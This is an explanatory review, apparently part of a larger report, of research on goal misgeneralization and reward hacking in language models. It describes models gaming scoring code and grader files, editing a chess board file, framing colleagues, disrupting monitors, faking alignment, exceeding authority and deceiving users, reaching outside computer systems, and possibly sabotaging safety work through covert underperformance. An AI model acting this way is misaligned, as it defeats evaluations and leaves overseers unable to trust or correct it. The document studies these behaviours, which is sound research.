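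Armstrong and colleagues instead let their agent collect images, without rewards, from 50 of the new CoinRun levels. Their algorithm produced two candidate goals, a person picked the right one, and the agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the person's choice, a cautious version that pursued both candidates reached 65.42%. Both results are real progress over 59%, but the algorithm is proprietary to Armstrong's company, which makes it hard to judge how far the method would extend.

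### Language models in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin example. The idea clearly applies to language models in principle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that learns to judge code from labels that are always correct. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what the human engineer would say about it. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on code that the engineer misjudges. This is an argument about what could happen, but clean experimental cases are scarcer.

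*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always labelled A. The model learned to choose answers by position. As in CoinRun, the feedback was correct and a proxy was available. The case meets the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization if the model could still work out the right answers when they moved. But the researchers deliberately made position match correctness, and always choosing A is a very simple goal.

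Evidence from a commercial developer is more relevant to 7.1 but fits the definitions less well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests that gave them a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar scenarios cut Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons brought it down to about 3%, and more data of that kind brought it to about 1%.

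But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas matched the best test result with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of about 85 million, and it did better on the audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

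Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the original misbehaviour, and concluded that gaps in the safety training had largely caused it. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They think the model reverted to patterns from its earlier training on general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

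If they are right, the case meets part of the 2022 definitions, because the feedback was not the main problem and the model could behave as intended, as it did in most runs. But the case lacks a rival goal that explains the other runs. A 22% average across blackmail, sabotage and framing doesn't look like the competent pursuit of a single goal, and falling back on older patterns is different from learning a proxy that training rewarded. The narrow fix is also ambiguous, since the model may have learned to behave well only in scenarios that resemble the test, or it may have learned a good lesson too weakly to apply it elsewhere.

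Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a practitioner's judgement about many training efforts, and it makes the result from Kutasov and colleagues look less like a fluke. Poor generalization alone isn't goal misgeneralization under either definition, because a model can stop behaving well outside its training data without pursuing another goal.

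Finding out whether an unintended goal is driving a model's behavior may require the kind of internal study that Mini and colleagues did on a maze agent, but on a far larger system. Lindsey writes that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

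## Reward hacking in language models, 2025 and 2026

The CoastRunners agent could not have known the purpose of a boat race. Language models can usually describe what their users want, so ignorance of the goal is a less convincing explanation when they exploit a test.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published the first widely cited rates of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report deals mostly with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. METR ran o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. The model hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and roughly 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run.

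In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program traced back through the running code, found that answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to take almost no time.

On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and also gave the model the idea of doing so, but adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software around the model was different. METR also searched more thoroughly for hacks on RE-Bench, reading every run in the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed hacking, while on HCAST it read only runs that another model had flagged. When METR tried both detection methods on runs by an older Claude model, the two methods together found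 five hacks, and each missed at least one. The 0.7% rate on HCAST is therefore probably too low, and the 43-fold difference between the benchmarks does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring code.

METR also checked whether o3 had misunderstood the task. After o3 planned the graphics-chip hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR tried adding different instructions, such as telling o3 not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. o3 gave its answers about the first task after making the plan, so they don't prove that it considered the user's intention while acting. But it probably didn't misunderstand the second task, since it kept planning to hack despite plain instructions.

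o3 is now an old model, but the problem has outlasted it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers newer agents, and found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. This can't be compared directly with the 2025 rates, because it leaves out failed runs.

### Does reinforcement learning raise the rate?

METR's explanation is that models learn to cheat during training, where cheating earns reward, and then cheat in tests that look similar. Outside researchers can rarely retrain a commercial model to check this, so they compare models that share an origin but differ in later training.

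In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly or by taking a shortcut. One task was to find certain records in a large log. An honest solution takes about eight steps, but in one run o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

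DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. Each model faced 40 single tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts separately, each model faced 180 tasks, and the rates correspond to one exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, even though tasks in the same chain aren't independent.

This comparison rules out anything the siblings share as the cause of the difference, including their architecture and initial training on text. It doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, whereas R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may hack more because of the training it received, or because it missed the training that teaches a model to behave like an assistant. Separating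 these explanations would require training copies of one model that differ only in the reward.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) partly avoids this problem by using pairs of models in which developers had trained the second from the first. The researchers built eight settings, several of them unrelated to programming. In one, a customer service agent could withhold the link for rating its work from angry customers. In another, the model had to summarise an article, but the file was empty and the automatic check accepted any summary in the right format.

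The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. R1's rate was 56% higher than DeepSeek-V3's, whereas Thaman's benchmark found a more than twentyfold difference with R1-Zero, a different model. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but R1-Zero looks like a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does to an ordinary released model.

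Across the pairs, exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. This is roughly the pattern to expect if reinforcement learning is responsible, since all the models were trained on mathematics and code. Ability also explains part of the increase, because a model must be able to operate a system to exploit it, and some of the earlier models struggled to make progress on the more complicated tasks.

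The effect of longer reasoning was weaker. Every model exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and each model had at least one setting where the trend reversed. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. This suggests that hacking does not always result from long deliberation.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried letting the model give up on a task and telling it not to exploit a particular feature of the setting, neither of which needs retraining. Both reduced exploits substantially but didn't eliminate them. These results are better than METR's with o3, perhaps because the instructions were more specific. Thaman instead closed off the shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's files. That cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), which implies a fall from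 about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. However, models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions.

### Safe behaviour by accident

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models in gridworlds. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. In the relevant worlds, the agent observes a reward, and a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward raised that reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and settled on it before discovering the safer one.

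They also tested larger models without extra training. In a gridworld that measures whether an agent avoids interfering with attempts to interrupt it, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41, about the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it. A low rate of misbehaviour can come from confusion as well as from good training, and the score alone doesn't show which.

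In a boat-race gridworld, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarding tile instead of going round the track. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but it is at least partly a capability failure, because the model collected only about 9 of roughly 50 possible points of observed reward. An agent that was good at gaming the reward would have scored far more. The prompt also had not told the model the goal. A clearer case of reward hacking occurred in a world with a hazardous short cut, where the same model earned about 28 points of observed reward but only 13 on the hidden score.

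### The chess dispute

Some critics think tests like these prompt the behaviour they are meant to discover. The best-known argument is about a chess test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Palisade expected reasoning models to keep pursuing goals despite obstacles, even when people didn't want them to. It asked models to beat Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes altered the board or disabled its opponent instead of playing on. *Help keep AI under human control*, a Palisade fundraising appeal, reports a larger effect with o3.

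Critics argue that "hacking" and "cheating" are loaded words for a sensible reading of a vague request. The prompt told the model to win, gave it access to the computer's files and encouraged it to look around. It didn't describe the task as a tournament or a test of chess skill, and no security measures prevented the model from editing the game file. A programmer might edit such a file for many innocent reasons, they say, and a person given this task could reasonably take it for a lateral-thinking puzzle.

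Defenders of the study reply that chess has well-known rules, that most of the models tested did not break them under the same instructions, and that o3 still broke them under less suggestive prompts. More basically, they argue that specification gaming is about vague instructions. They say that nobody thought the CoastRunners boat was malicious, and that users will give real agents equally careless instructions.

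The defenders are right that the episode counts as specification gaming and that it is useful to know which models do this. But as the critics argue, if a model may reasonably have thought that editing the file was allowed, the edit is poor evidence that it would act against a user's known wishes. Whether it would do so is the more important question for 7.1. Palisade Research itself says that behavioural research so far "mostly produces existence proofs".

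The same objection applies to some of Thaman's exploits, because the prompt did not forbid reading the grader's file. It applies much less to METR's result, because o3 kept cheating after being told not to. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate test that adapted the chess and RE-Bench set-ups, also found that o3 hacked far more than any of the other four models, often after being told not to.

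### From gaming a test to wider misconduct

For 7.1, cheating on coding tests matters less than whether learning to cheat makes a model behave badly elsewhere, which would be a case of emergent misalignment. Thaman recounts a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which training a model on examples of harmless reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

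Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model knowledge of certain hacks, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where those hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests, in some cases by sabotaging work or pretending to be better aligned than they were. Some countermeasures reduced this effect, including inoculation prompting, which presents hacking as permitted during training. This suggests that the spread of misbehavior depends partly on how hacking is presented in training, and not just on the hacking itself.

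The set-up is artificial because the researchers planted the knowledge and left the tasks open to hacks they had chosen. Anthropic's model and training methods are also private. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved in two of the six tests and on average across all six. Each model had two training runs with different random seeds.

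| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. These are better controls than sibling models because the only planned difference is whether hacking works. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to hack than its control did. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

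The researchers found consistent reward hacking but inconsistent wider misalignment. Most of the increase in misalignment came from one test, and the same model gave quite different results with a different seed. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, the largest model became significantly less misaligned. Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misconduct, but these experiments don't show that it usually does. The scores also don't look much like the result of one new goal, which would probably show up more evenly across tests and runs.

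### Evidence from real use

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intention. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it avoids the complaint that such tests are contrived. METR took 18 cases from its own tests of ability and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use.

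In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of what it had done.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often models cheat. METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, and 21 of the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave. METR also warns that companies could have missed or withheld worse incidents.

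METR's broader judgement in its progress report comes closest to drawing the distinction that 7.1 blurs. METR judged that agents on hard tasks routinely overstepped or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

In a set of serious incidents at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during four security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic at first thought the models had believed everything was simulated, but later concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence to the contrary and had recklessly kept working on the task. When the most serious episode was replayed with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's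 behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide evidence, and no single root cause. The biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on. The behaviour occurred in tests, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, but it did harm outsiders.

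Reports from users cover more of everyday life but are much weaker evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 transcripts posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They counted 698 incidents related to scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But people were also using agents more, and no one knows how many sessions passed without an incident.

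The definition is also broad. An incident qualified if it scored at least five out of nine, which it could do by showing misalignment without concealment. Many transcripts were screenshots, which are easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do give a good reason why ordinary incident databases hold so few such cases. Those databases rely heavily on news stories, which rarely cover a coding agent ignoring an instruction.

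Developers can train against a known failure, or at least test for it. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for the newer model. But around the time of Astra's launch, Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model was sabotaging safety work it disliked.

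Sabotage of that kind would lower the model's score, so it would not be reward hacking. It would look more like the conflict with designers' goals that 7.1 describes. Williams's worry doesn't establish that such sabotage happened, but sabotage would be hard to rule out. Transformer reports that OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert underperformance. OpenAI relies mainly on the model being well aligned, and treats monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an extra layer of protection.
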